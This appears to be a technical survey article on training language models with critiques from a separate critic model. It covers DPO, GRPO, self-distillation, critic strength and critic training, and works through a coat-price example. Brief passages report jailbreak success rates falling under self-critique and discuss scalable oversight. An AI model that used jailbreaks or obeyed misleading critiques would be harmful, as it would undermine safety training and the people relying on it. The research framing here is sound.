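# Training language models to correct themselves with error hints from a separate critic model

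## How a critic's hint becomes part of training

Training with error hints improves a large language model using written feedback from a second model. The model in training (the learner) answers a question, and the second model (the critic) describes in ordinary words what is wrong with the answer (the critique). The learner then receives some or all of the critique, called the hint, and tries again. So far, this is the same as a user telling a chatbot that it has made a mistake. In training, an algorithm then uses the second attempt, or the change that the hint causes in the learner's probabilities, to adjust the learner's weights, the numbers inside the network that determine its behaviour. If this works, the learner stops making the mistake even without a critic.

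The usual alternatives to a critic's hints are reinforcement learning and distillation. Reinforcement learning, as developers usually apply it to language models, gives the learner a single number per answer, often just marking it right or wrong. Distillation trains the learner on a better model's text or probabilities, which carry far more information, but the most capable models may have no better model to learn from. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) places written criticism between the two, since it carries more information than a score and takes less effort to produce than a full demonstration.

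### One question through the loop

A shop cuts the price of an $80 coat by 25% and then adds 10% tax. The customer should pay $66, because the discount takes off $20 and the tax adds $6 to the remaining $60.

1. The learner receives the question, x, and writes a first answer, y0. It subtracts 25 dollars instead of 25 percent, gets $55, adds the tax correctly and arrives at $60.50.
2. The critic reads x and y0 and writes a hint, c: the discount is a percentage of the price and not a number of dollars.
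3. The learner reads x, y0 and c and writes a revision, y1. It now gets $66.
4. A training algorithm turns some part of this record into a change of the learner's weights, aimed at what the learner writes when it sees x alone.
5. Later, someone tests the learner on questions with no critic and no hint, and only the first answer counts.

Most of the difficulty is in step 4. Training a model to use hints better (step 3) is fairly easy, but it may not help at step 5. Song and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with critiques from Qwen3-235B, a model almost thirty times larger. In one condition, they rewarded both attempts and left the critique in the conversation as extra context. First-answer accuracy was then about the same as after training without any feedback, at 35.2% against 37.3% on Knights and Knaves, a logic puzzle about who lies and who tells the truth, and 52.3% against 52.6%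 on MATH500, a set of competition problems. Another puzzle, Binary Matrix, was a large exception (95.0% against 12.5%), so this is only a tendency. The two methods that used the critique to train the first answer reached 80.2% and 88.0% on Knights and Knaves. Their gains on MATH500 were much smaller, reaching 54.8% and 56.7%. The tasks were puzzles, mathematics and creative writing, and none measured honesty or harmlessness.

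The hint is removed at the end because users want a good answer the first time, and a human reviewer or large critic model usually isn't available after deployment, although a compiler can still report errors. *MulFeRL* (2026) similarly uses feedback from GPT-4o during training and turns it off by default at test time.

### Repairing an answer and repairing the model

*Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (Pan, Saxon and colleagues, 2024) describes three roles in any such correction: a language model writes an output, a critic uses the question and output to produce feedback, and a refiner uses all three to produce a new output. In the coat example, the learner is both language model and refiner. The survey then sorts methods by when the correction happens. Training-time correction changes the model's weights. Post-hoc correction revises a finished answer without changing them,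 so the model may well answer $60.50 again when another customer asks about the same coat. The advantages of post-hoc correction are that it works on closed models, whose weights can't be changed by anyone outside the company, and that it can use feedback in full sentences without converting it.

The same hint can be used as a prompt or for training, and its wording doesn't show which. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma et al., 2026) gives the example of a message that step 3 contains an error and that the model should divide by 2, not 4. Used as a prompt, the message changes one answer. If it is also used to update the weights, it affects every later conversation. Both uses have drawbacks for safety, because a correction made only in a prompt offers no protection in later conversations, while a mistaken correction trained into the weights persists.

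### Hints, scores and solutions

For the coat, a score would be 0. The learner would get the same 0 for forgetting the tax or for misreading the price, so it would have to find the fault by trial. A corrected answer would be the full working, 80 × 0.75 × 1.10 = 66, written by the critic or by a person. The learner can copy this working without ever locating the step that went wrong. A reference solution is a known correct solution, typically from the dataset. It exists before the learner writes anything, so it doesn't depend on y0. A trainer can show it to the critic for comparison with y0 and still keep it from the learner.

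A hint responds to the learner's first answer, y0, and leaves the calculation to the learner. The line between hints and other kinds of feedback is not sharp. For example, "The discount should come to $20" is a hint, but it also gives away most of the solution. At the other extreme, *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of learning from rewards, counts "The score of this response is 3 out of 5" as a critique because it is in natural language. In training, that sentence functions as a score, and a learner cannot do much with it.

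Song and colleagues tested how much the content of a critique matters by replacing it with one sentence stating that the previous answer was correct or incorrect, keeping everything else the same. Their distillation method, which trains the first answer on the hinted second attempt, did clearly worse with this bare verdict than with full critiques on both Knights and Knaves and MATH500. When they only rewarded both attempts, the swap made little difference to first-answer accuracy on Knights and Knaves, as one would expect if neither text was influencing the first answer. A more informative hint is worth producing only when the training step can carry its information over to the first answer.

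### Supervised fine-tuning and preference pairs

Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability that a model writes a given text in response to a given prompt. Write π(y | x) for the probability that the learner produces y when it sees x. Fine-tuning on the revision then means lowering

loss = −log π(y1 | x),

which is a sum over the tokens of y1 (a token is a word or a piece of a word). The condition contains only x. The learner wrote the $66 solution with y0 and c in front of it, and the update makes it likelier to write that solution with neither. Trainers usually keep only the revisions that a checker accepts, which goes by the name of rejection-sampling fine-tuning. A failed revision then contributes nothing.

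A preference pair consists of two answers to the same question and a mark for the better one. The loop supplies such pairs as a by-product, with y1 preferred and y0 rejected. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced the standard way to train on them, DPO, which needs no reinforcement learning and no separate model to assign rewards. Its loss for the coat is

loss = −log σ( β · [ log( π(y1 | x) / π_ref(y1 | x) ) − log( π(y0 | x) / π_ref(y0 | x) ) ] ).

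Here π_ref is a frozen copy of the learner from before training, σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a constant that the trainer sets. At the start the learner equals its frozen copy, so both logarithms are 0 and the loss is log 2. The loss falls as the learner makes the $66 answer more likely, and the $60.50 answer less likely, than the frozen copy does. The comparison with π_ref also helps keep the learner close to its starting point, a constraint that *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes as implicit in the loss. The formula has no term for where the error occurs, so the loss treats all of y0 as the bad answer, including the tax step, which both answers handle correctly.

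### Group-relative rewards

In reinforcement learning the learner samples answers, receives a reward for each and becomes likelier to repeat what earned more than expected. "Than expected" requires a baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to the same question and takes their average reward as the baseline. In its simple form, the advantage of answer i in a group of G answers is

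A_i = r_i − (r_1 + … + r_G) / G,

where r_i is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. (The original version also divides by the spread of the rewards.) The update multiplies the gradient of each answer's log-probability by its advantage. Suppose the learner answers the coat question four times and gets $66 once. The mean is 0.25, the right answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has −0.25.

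Now suppose all four answers are $60.50, which is wrong. The mean reward is 0, so every advantage is 0 − 0 = 0 and the question contributes no gradient. Four right answers have the same effect, though this matters less. If the learner succeeds with probability p, the chance that all G answers in a group are right or all are wrong is p^G + (1 − p)^G. With eight answers, that chance is about 66% at a 5% success rate and about 92% at a 1% success rate. The signal therefore often disappears on hard questions, where the learner has most to gain. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) calls such problems the dead zone and found them common. On its hard split, ordinary GRPO solved only about 35% of the problems given sixteen attempts at each.

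The zero comes from using the group mean as the baseline. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) replaces that mean with a fixed threshold, so that right answers get +1 and wrong answers get −1 regardless of the rest of the group. An all-wrong group then produces a gradient, but this gradient only pushes the learner away from the answers it sampled and contains no information about percentages. A hint, by contrast, may lead to a correct revision on a question where plain sampling produced no correct answers.

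The same arithmetic applies to rewards for safe behaviour. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) points out that a group of unsafe answers that all earn the same reward yields no reward-driven gradient, and neither does a group of eight refusals that all earn full marks. The paper uses this to explain why GRPO learned only on a larger set of prompts. The explanation is plausible but unmeasured, because the paper did not report how many groups had uniform rewards.

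### KL divergence and the token signal

A second weakness of GRPO is that it gives every token of an answer the same advantage, which *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation* (2026) calls a granularity mismatch. In y0, it penalizes the mistaken "25" and the correct "10% tax" equally. A hint makes it possible to assign blame more finely, because one can run the same model over the same text with and without the hint in its context and compare the probabilities token by token. The model with the hint in its context is called the hinted model.

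At one point in the coat answer, the learner has written "80 −" and must choose the next token. The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

| Next token | Without the hint | With the hint | Token signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.70 | 0.10 | −1.95 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 0.80 | +1.39 |
| other | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |

The last column is the log-probability of a token with the hint minus its log-probability without it. With h for everything the learner has written so far, and t for the token in question,

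token signal = log π(t | x, c, h) − log π(t | x, h).

The signal is negative where the hint makes a token less likely and positive where the hint makes it more likely. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) show a real example in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*. They asked Qwen3-8B for a Python function that returns the numbers up to n, got one that included n, and gave the feedback "Don't include n." The signal was around zero over most of the original answer and negative at the few tokens that contained the error. The model did not have to write a second answer, since the procedure only recomputes the probabilities of the tokens in the first.

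Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence condenses the comparison at one position into a single number. For two probability distributions p and q over the same tokens,

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(i) · log( p(i) / q(i) ).

The divergence is 0 when the two distributions agree exactly and grows as they differ more. Its value depends on the order in which they are compared. In the table, the divergence of the unhinted distribution from the hinted one is 1.08, and the reverse is 0.91. Self-distillation trains the learner without the hint to match the token probabilities it has with the hint, by lowering such a divergence at every position. Averaging the token signals in the table, each weighted by its token's probability without the hint, gives −1.08, which is the first divergence with its sign reversed. Hübotter and colleagues derive the general version, in which the gradient of this loss has the form of an ordinary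 reinforcement-learning update with the token signal in place of GRPO's advantage. A developer with a working GRPO pipeline can therefore keep most of it and replace the advantages with token signals.

This method still works when every answer in a group is wrong, because each wrong answer can have its own hint and its own signals. But the signal measures only how much the hint changes the model's predictions, so a false hint that the model follows produces a signal just as definite as a true one does.

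*Inductive Feedback for Mixed-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists several kinds of context that a teacher can have during training but the learner lacks when it is used: a reference solution, the output of running a program, or verbal feedback. The formula works with any of them in place of c. Results for one kind may not hold for the others, and many published results concern program output or reference solutions rather than a critic's hints.

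### Where the method comes from

The pieces of the loop were in place by 2022, though in a project meant to help people evaluate answers that are hard to judge. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI fine-tuned language models on human demonstrations of several linked tasks, including answering a question, criticising an answer, and rewriting an answer in response to a criticism. The same model wrote the answers and the critiques. In one example, the model summarised a story's setting as a medieval kingdom. After a critique that the setting was a video game, the rewritten summary placed the kingdom in Minecraft.

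People who saw the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws in summaries. The part of the study most relevant to honesty used summaries that human writers had made deliberately misleading. Readers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with the model's help, against 27% without it. Only large models improved their summaries by rewriting them, and a critique beat asking for a better version only when the researchers sampled several critiques and kept the one the model rated most helpful. With equal computation, sampling more rewrites without any critique looked like the stronger option. The study also found no clear sign that larger models were closing the gap between recognising a poor answer and naming its flaw, and this gap limits what any hint can contain. Saunders and colleagues hoped that critiques could later be used as a training signal for hard tasks.

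Others took that step soon after. Constitutional AI used revisions that a model made under written principles, and learning from language feedback used revisions based on human comments. In 2023, Wang and colleagues presented Shepherd, an early example of a separate model tuned specifically to write critiques. Tayal and colleagues say it gave more actionable feedback than untuned models did.

By 2026 there were enough variants for Tayal and colleagues to survey them and rank them by how much of the critique's text is kept in training. The ranking starts with methods that keep the whole critique in the learner's context, followed by methods that use verbal judgements only to decide which answers to train on, then methods that reduce a judgement to a number per reasoning step, and finally preference training, which keeps only which of two answers won. A DPO pair from the coat example, for instance,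 drops the sentence about percentages and keeps only its result. The token signal is harder to place, because the hinted model reads the entire hint but passes on only one number per token. Tayal and colleagues also warn that a model trained on full critiques may learn to obey critiques in general, including wrong ones.

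## Choosing a critic that is stronger than, equal to or weaker than the model

Before the training loop can run, the trainer has to choose a critic. It can be stronger than the model being trained, about equal to it (or even a copy of it), or weaker. Strength here means how well a model does the task on its own.

### Whether the learner can be its own critic

A model can act as its own critic, which avoids the need for a second model. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* by prompting a model without changing its weights. They asked it for an answer, then a review of that answer, then a new answer based on the review. After two rounds, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, fell from 75.9% to 74.7% for GPT-3.5 and from 95.5% to 89.0% for GPT-4. On multiple-choice commonsense questions, GPT-3.5's accuracy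 fell from 75.8% to 41.8%. When GPT-3.5 changed a GSM8K answer, it was more likely to replace a correct answer with a wrong one than to fix a mistake.

Earlier papers had reported gains from the same procedure because they used the answer key to decide when to stop. The model therefore never reviewed a correct answer, so reviewing could not lower its accuracy. When Huang and colleagues used the key, GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K also rose, from 75.9% to 84.3%. The model could correct some wrong answers but could not identify which answers were wrong.

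These results come from 2023 models and are weak evidence about current ones. Two of the paper's checks are still useful for judging any claim about critics. The first is to compare methods that use the same number of responses. On GSM8K, copies of a model that debated one another reached 83.0% with nine responses, while a majority vote over nine independent answers reached 88.2%. The second is to write a good first prompt. On a constrained writing task, a first prompt that stated the requirements fully scored 81.8%, and self-correction then lowered the score to 75.1%.

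A model may miss its own error because it lacks the knowledge to see it, or because nothing prompts it to look. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated the two by planting the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. The measure is

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message).

Across 14 open models without reasoning training, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the planted error reduced it by 89.3% on average, so in most of these cases the model had the knowledge to correct the error. Tsui traces the problem to fine-tuning data, since the typical example in ordinary instruction datasets contains no self-correction words. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,306 reasoning traces, which do contain them, cut its blind spot by 76.0%. Reasoning models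 had small or negative blind spots.

This is a reason to put the answer in a separate conversation, even when the critic has the same weights as the learner. The benefit is probably much smaller than 64.5% suggests, because that figure comes from planted errors. When Tsui took errors that models had made naturally and presented them as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Still, spotting an error and avoiding it seem to be partly separate abilities. In *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a teacher model kept recognising errors in solutions that it could no longer continue correctly.

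Later results on self-correction by prompting are mixed. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods on seven datasets, averaging scores over several models. Self-Refine, in which a model comments on its own answer and rewrites it, raised the average on all six datasets for which the paper reports its results. The gains ranged from 1.1 points on commonsense questions to 22.1 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Reflexion, which has the model reflect on its failed attempts, lowered the average on GSM8K by 18.8 points without external tools and raised it by 3.4 with them. But CRITIC, which also uses tools, lowered the GSM8K average by 9.0 points.

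I would not put much weight on the GPQA gain.

The models' baseline was 18.56%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so part of the improvement may come from fixing malformed or missing answers. DeepSeek-V3, which had already learned to check its answers during training, stayed close to its baseline on most tasks.

### How accurate the critic has to be

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Theoretical Understanding of Self-Correction through In-context Alignment*, offer a theory of why critic accuracy matters so much. Their setting is far simpler than language. The true answer to a question x is a linear function of x, the model has already seen several attempts y1, y2, … at it, and the critic has attached a number to each attempt. A better attempt has a smaller squared error. For two attempts, with W as the model's current estimate of the linear function, the probability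 that y1 ranks above y2 is

P(y1 above y2) = exp(−‖Wx − y1‖²) / [ exp(−‖Wx − y1‖²) + exp(−‖Wx − y2‖²) ].

Raising this probability moves the model's answer, Wx, towards the attempt that the critic rated higher. According to the theorem, a transformer (the standard architecture of language models) can have weights that make it perform such a step of gradient descent just by reading the attempts and ratings. This construction needs N − 1 stacked blocks to rank N attempts. On this account, the critic's ratings work as training labels inside the context, and wrong ratings do the same damage as wrong labels.

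The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but not that ordinary training finds them. It also reduces a critique to its rating, so it can't explain why a sentence about percentages would help more than a low score. In experiments on BBQ, a test of social bias in question answering, Wang and colleagues found that revisions got worse as they added more errors to a perfectly accurate critic. Up to three rounds of revision helped with the accurate critic, but results deteriorated after about one round when the model critiqued itself. Critiques in words worked better than numbers. A model with 1.8 billion parameters failed to improve even with the accurate critic, so the model also has to be able to use the hints.

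Self-critique worked best on harmful requests. Vicuna-7b, an open chat model, was almost always right when it checked whether its own reply was harmful. When it checked and rewrote its replies, the success rate of one automated jailbreak (a prompt built to defeat safety training) fell from 95% to 1%, and that of another fell from 91% to 29%. Harmful text is presumably much easier to recognise than a flawed proof, so a critic only as strong as the model is more plausible for harmlessness than for hard reasoning. Attack success rates don't measure how many harmless requests the same check would refuse.

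### What outside information adds

Tayal and colleagues point out that no form of internal feedback helps a model that lacks the relevant fact, and that self-correction gets worse when the source of the critique shares the generator's blind spots. A critic with other information, such as a user who knows what a program was supposed to do, doesn't have this limit.

In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) measured how much feedback on an error helps a model fix it. They took strong answers to 500 difficult prompts and had a model plant errors in them, such as by swapping cause and effect or dropping a crucial detail. Two models then revised the damaged answers, once with feedback on the error and once with only a request to improve them. The study repeated the comparison on 1,000 real conversations in which users had objected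 to a reply.

| Model that revises | Errors | Resolved without feedback | Resolved with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | planted | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | planted | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | real conversations | 70% | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B | real conversations | 26% | 53% |

The larger model fixed most of the errors without feedback, so without the no-feedback column, all of those repairs would have appeared to come from the feedback. The feedback on planted errors also included instructions for fixing them, which makes it closer to a corrected answer than to a hint. Weaker feedback helped less. The larger model resolved 89.7% of the errors when told only that something was wrong, and 92.8% when given a description of the problem. The figures for real conversations are rough because the judge model that decided whether each issue was resolved often disagreed with human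 annotators. Its agreement with them was only 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.81 on planted errors.

The study's other finding is a problem for critics that are equal to the model. Don-Yehiya and colleagues selected the planted errors that Gemini 3 Flash had fixed only with feedback, then showed the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro the revisions made with and without it. Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred the repaired version only 54.6% of the time, and 34% of the time in real conversations. A judge that is no better informed than the learner tends to overlook repairs that needed outside information. The experiment tested judges rather than critics and did not train a model, but a trainer who used such a judge to filter hints would discard some of the most valuable ones.

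### The case for a weaker critic

Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* that a critic can be useful without being able to do the task. A weak supervisor has to solve the problem to supply labels, or tell right answers from wrong ones to supply verdicts. A critic only has to give a useful hint, such as that a condition is missing or a boundary case needs checking. The stronger model then uses its own knowledge to correct the answer. In the coat problem, a critic that couldn't do the calculation might still prompt the model to check what the 25% refers to.

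The argument holds only if the direction doesn't mislead the model. A critic that mistook the 25 for dollars would push a correct answer of $66 towards $60.50. A weak critic therefore still has to judge the task well enough to know that a direction is sound, though this is easier than labelling.

Jin and colleagues first tried the idea without training. Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) answered a question, Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion) criticised the answer, and Phi-4 revised it. On GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, accuracy rose from 50.51% to 51.99% with one attempt. The share of questions with at least one right answer in sixteen attempts (pass@16) rose from 83.84% to 90.40%. On IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys checkable instructions such as a length limit, accuracy with one attempt rose from 61.61% to 72.11%. Qwen3-1.7B solved 40.00% of 60 competition problems by itself, but its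 critiques raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, from 71.67% to 75.00%, a gain of two problems.

The pass@16 result on GPQA is less impressive than it looks, because random guessing among four options would find the right one at least once in sixteen attempts about 99% of the time (1 − 0.75^16). A critique that only made Phi-4's answers vary more would therefore also raise pass@16. The one-attempt score is a better guide, and it rose by about three questions out of 198.

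Jin and colleagues tested whether critique quality matters by reusing critiques across attempts at the same question. Where possible, they took the "best" critique from an attempt in which the revision corrected a wrong answer, and the "worst" from one in which it replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

| Critique that Phi-4 received | GPQA Diamond, pass@16 | IFEval, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| None, and no revision | 83.84% | 77.82% |
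| The one written for that answer | 90.40% | 90.76% |
| Best | 92.42% | 90.94% |
| Random | 87.37% | 88.54% |
| Worst | 83.33% | 87.99% |

Critique quality clearly makes some difference on GPQA. But the researchers needed the answer key to pick the best and worst critiques, so the table doesn't show how a weak supervisor could find good ones. The best critiques might also have contained the correct option. If so, reusing them would pass on the answer and not a general direction, as Jin and colleagues suggest.

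On IFEval, Phi-4 kept about ten points of the thirteen-point gain even with the worst critiques. This suggests that much of the benefit came from a second attempt with the instructions in view, but the comparison has no condition in which Phi-4 revises without a critique. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) includes such a condition. There, the same model revises the same answers with no critique, with a generic request to improve, with a critique written for a different answer, and with the right critique. The results are evidence that the critique's content helped only if the right critique leads to better revisions than the other three conditions.

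Critique and revision also require extra model calls. Each critiqued attempt uses Phi-4 twice and Phi-4-mini once, so eight critiqued attempts should be compared with sixteen plain answers. In that comparison, critique scores higher on GPQA, at 86.36% against 83.84%, but four critiqued attempts score lower than eight plain answers, at 77.27% against 81.31%. Critique is ahead on IFEval whenever the number of Phi-4 calls is matched, but it is never ahead on the competition problems.

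### Training the stronger model on the weaker critic's hints

On-policy critique distillation (OPCD) turns these hints into training. In each epoch the learner writes eight answers to every question and the weak critic comments on each. The learner revises, and a filter with two checks decides what to keep:

keep = (the revision is correct) × (the critique is relevant and useful).

Each factor is 0 or 1, so a critique must pass both checks. The second check is included because a revision can be correct for reasons unrelated to the critique. The paper doesn't specify who or what applies this check. The first check depends only on the revision, so a critique of an already correct answer also passes it if the answer stays correct.

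OPCD then applies self-distillation to the learner's first answer, with a frozen copy of the learner as the hinted model. It uses the revision only to test the critique. In the next epoch, the learner writes new answers, and the critic comments on the new errors in them.

For instruction following, Jin and colleagues trained Phi-4 on 2,500 examples, with critiques from a fine-tuned Phi-4-mini. Without the critic, average accuracy on IFEval over eight samples rose from 61.60% to a best of 68.74%. This gain is roughly two thirds of what the critiques had added at one attempt without training, although the two set-ups differ somewhat. The share of prompts with at least one success in eight samples rose from 75.97% to 80.41%, at a different checkpoint.

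The result was much weaker on science questions. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 129 GPQA questions, with critiques from Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and tested it on another 121. Average accuracy rose from 38.22% to a peak of 42.67%, then fell to 39.26% by the end. The best eight-sample score was 76.86%, up from 70.25% at the start, but it came from the final checkpoint, not the one with the highest average accuracy. The loss rose from 4.07 to 16.13 during training, whereas it fell from 9.98 to about 2 in the instruction-following run. Jin and colleagues suspect that weak critiques give noisier guidance when every step of an argument has to be right. The gain may be mostly chance, because there were only 121 test questions and the peak was chosen on those same questions.

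### Whether this amounts to scalable oversight

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks that their supervisors find hard to check. Jin and colleagues present OPCD as a step towards solving it, but the training method doesn't support that claim well, because its filter first checks whether the revision is correct. GPQA has an answer key, and a program can check whether a response follows IFEval's instructions, but a supervisor who needs scalable oversight has neither. Using the weak critic to decide whether the revision is correct would bring back the judging that the method was designed to avoid.

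A trainer who has the answer key can also use it without a critic, by rewarding correct answers or fine-tuning on correct revisions. The reported training runs don't compare these methods with using a critic, so they don't show what the weak critic contributed beyond the key. The critic is most likely to help on questions where every answer the model gives without a hint is wrong, because ordinary rewards then give no gradient.

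The experiments without training are better evidence for the oversight claim. In them, Phi-4 received the critiques unfiltered and nobody consulted the answer key before scoring, so a real weak supervisor could have done the same. The gain was small on GPQA, and much of the gain on IFEval could have come from having a second attempt. The paper also uses "alignment" to mean obeying checkable instructions. None of these experiments includes the harder case of an answer that misleads a reader about a subject the critic doesn't understand.

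### What speaks for each critic

None of these studies trained one learner with critics of all three strengths, so the choice rests on indirect evidence. A stronger critic makes most sense where the learner lacks knowledge, since an equal one is likely to lack the same knowledge. Qwen3-8B's larger gains from user feedback also suggest this. But even an accurate diagnosis doesn't help if the revision fails to address it. In *A²utoLPBench* (2026), GPT-5.4 set up optimisation problems and MiMo-V2.5, a critic from another developer, reviewed them. In one case the critic objected that a diet plan relied on rice alone and fell short on protein. GPT-5.4 changed the number but not the faulty set-up, and the critic then accepted the answer.

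An equal critic is cheap and always available, and it should preferably come from a different model family. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, had 37 models check one another's answers on nine benchmarks. They measured

verifier gain = (share of accepted answers that are correct) − (share of all answers that are correct),

which is the improvement from sampling answers until the checker accepts one. The gain was smallest when a model checked itself and largest when the checker came from another family, and it shrank as the two models' answers became more alike. Better solvers were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their relatives. Lu and colleagues studied verdicts and not hints, but a critic has to notice an error before it can describe one. Self-critique isn't useless in training, though: in *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores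 Cannot Search* (2026) it recovered most of the gain over GRPO that an oracle critic's critiques produced.

For the most capable models, the only separate critics are equal or weaker ones. Training can make up for some of the difference in size. In *SCOPE* (2026), a fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter model scored higher on one overall measure of locating faulty steps in agents' work than a 7-billion-parameter model that had not been fine-tuned. A weaker critic is easiest to justify when a program or answer key can test the revision, because the test can be used to filter out misleading hints. Without such a test, before training on the critic's hints, a trainer should at least check whether they lead to better revisions than a second attempt without hints.

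## Training the critic by what its hints achieve

A trainer who measures whether hints lead to better revisions can also use that measurement to train the critic, rewarding it according to how good the answering model's revision is. Most of the methods below update only the critic's weights, not the answering model's.

A critique can be accurate, specific and well written and still not help the model that receives it. Having a judge model rate the critique and skipping the revision would take less compute, but it could miss this problem. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* tested this on 1,000 prompts from WritingBench, a set of writing tasks that each have their own scoring criteria. In one set of comparisons, the researchers replaced an 8-billion-parameter critic with one of 32 or 70 billion and kept the first answers and the reviser the same. In the other,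 they kept the critiques and replaced the reviser with a larger model. gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, rated each critique by itself and then rated its uptake, meaning whether the revision did what the critique asked. WritingBench's own evaluator scored the answers. All changes are on a ten-point scale.

| Change | Critique quality | Uptake | Improvement from revising |
|---|---|---|---|
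| Larger critic, same reviser | +0.10 to +0.33 | −0.22 to +0.04 | +0.02 to +0.15 |
| Larger reviser, same critique | none | +1.00 to +1.76 | +0.31 to +0.56 |

The larger critics wrote better critiques by the judge's standards, but the resulting revisions were hardly better. One prompt asked for changes to a martial-arts story. The 32-billion-parameter critic proposed reworking the symbolism, the rival, the climax, the ending and the dialogue all at once, and the 8-billion-parameter reviser managed only fragments of this. The smaller critic suggested local changes, such as adding a rival, and the reviser made most of them. The judge gave the larger critic's critique a higher quality score (9.00 against 8.33) but a much lower uptake score (3.50 against 8.75). The researchers chose this case to illustrate the pattern, and larger critics still did slightly better on average.

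In mathematics, too, a critic can get much better at judging answers without giving much more help in correcting them. In *RefCritic*, Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on about 10,000 critiques from a larger model, keeping only critiques with a correct verdict. On problems from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, fine-tuning raised the accuracy of the critic's verdicts from 51.8% to 80.6%. Yet revising with its critiques raised the answering model's accuracy only from 14.4% to 15.0%. The critiques often located the error but gave only vague advice on fixing it.

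### Fine-tuning on critiques written with extra information

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen hints that a critic already sometimes writes, so critic training usually starts with fine-tuning on good examples. A model can write these examples itself if it is given information that it won't have later.

Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models*, used reference solutions to train a model to write critiques. They found that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct often approved wrong solutions when it had nothing to compare them with, which they call rubber-stamping. Their method, SCRIT, gives the model a reference solution along with the solution to critique. The model lists the key ideas, checks the solution up to its first error, gives a verdict and writes a corrected solution. The same model then checks the correction without the reference, and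 the researchers discard every critique whose correction fails. About half of 665,000 solutions yielded a critique that passed. The rate was 92% on grade-school problems and 27% on olympiad problems, so the method supplies fewer critiques where they are hardest to write. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 170,000 of the critiques that passed, with the reference removed from the input.

After this training, the critic's accuracy at correcting deliberately wrong solutions rose from 39.7% to 50.0%. On its own solutions, accuracy after correction rose only from 61.7% to 62.9%, which matters if the learner and the critic are the same model. The critic wrote these corrections itself, so the scores don't show whether another model could use its critiques.

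*Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) began the same way but used program tests. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B received the test results for a program, including the exact error message if only some tests failed, and wrote a critique. The researchers then fine-tuned it to write such critiques from the program alone. This made the critic better at telling working programs from broken ones. But on CodeContests, a set of hard programming problems, 8.36% of revisions passed, the same as with the untrained critic. Revisions based on the new critiques broke almost as many working programs as they repaired.

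### Rewarding revisions that pass the tests

The next stage of their method, CTRL (critic training via reinforcement learning), rewards the critic for the results of its critiques. The critic samples several critiques of the same program, the frozen answering model writes one revision for each, and the reward is 1 if the revision passes all the tests and 0 otherwise. The original version of GRPO, which also divides by the rewards' spread, turns these rewards into advantages. Every revision in a group starts from the same program, so GRPO compares only critiques of the same mistakes. A group in which every revision fails gives no gradient, as in ordinary GRPO. The reward is also noisy, because the answering model may fail to use a good hint. Xie and colleagues found training unstable with PPO, an algorithm that uses a second network to predict rewards, because the predictions were too noisy.

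Accuracy after revision equals accuracy before it, plus the share of answers repaired, minus the share broken. With Qwen2.5-Coder also writing the programs, the pass rate on CodeContests after CTRL's critiques was 7.88 + 4.73 − 0.85 = 11.76%. With GPT-4o's critiques, the model repaired slightly more programs (4.85%) but broke more (2.06%), for a pass rate of 10.67%. The untrained critic also reached 11.76% when it could see the test results, whereas the CTRL critic read only the program. After five rounds of critique and revision, the pass rate with CTRL was 16.24%.

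Xie and colleagues also applied the critic to programs written by GPT-4o, which they describe as a stronger model. The table gives pass rates after one revision.

| Critic of GPT-4o's programs | CodeContests | LiveCodeBench | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.61% | 32.32% | 77.67% |
| Untrained Qwen2.5-Coder | 20.24% | 35.36% | 76.67% |
| GPT-4o | 20.97% | 34.82% | 77.41% |
| CTRL | 23.03% | 33.39% | 77.83% |

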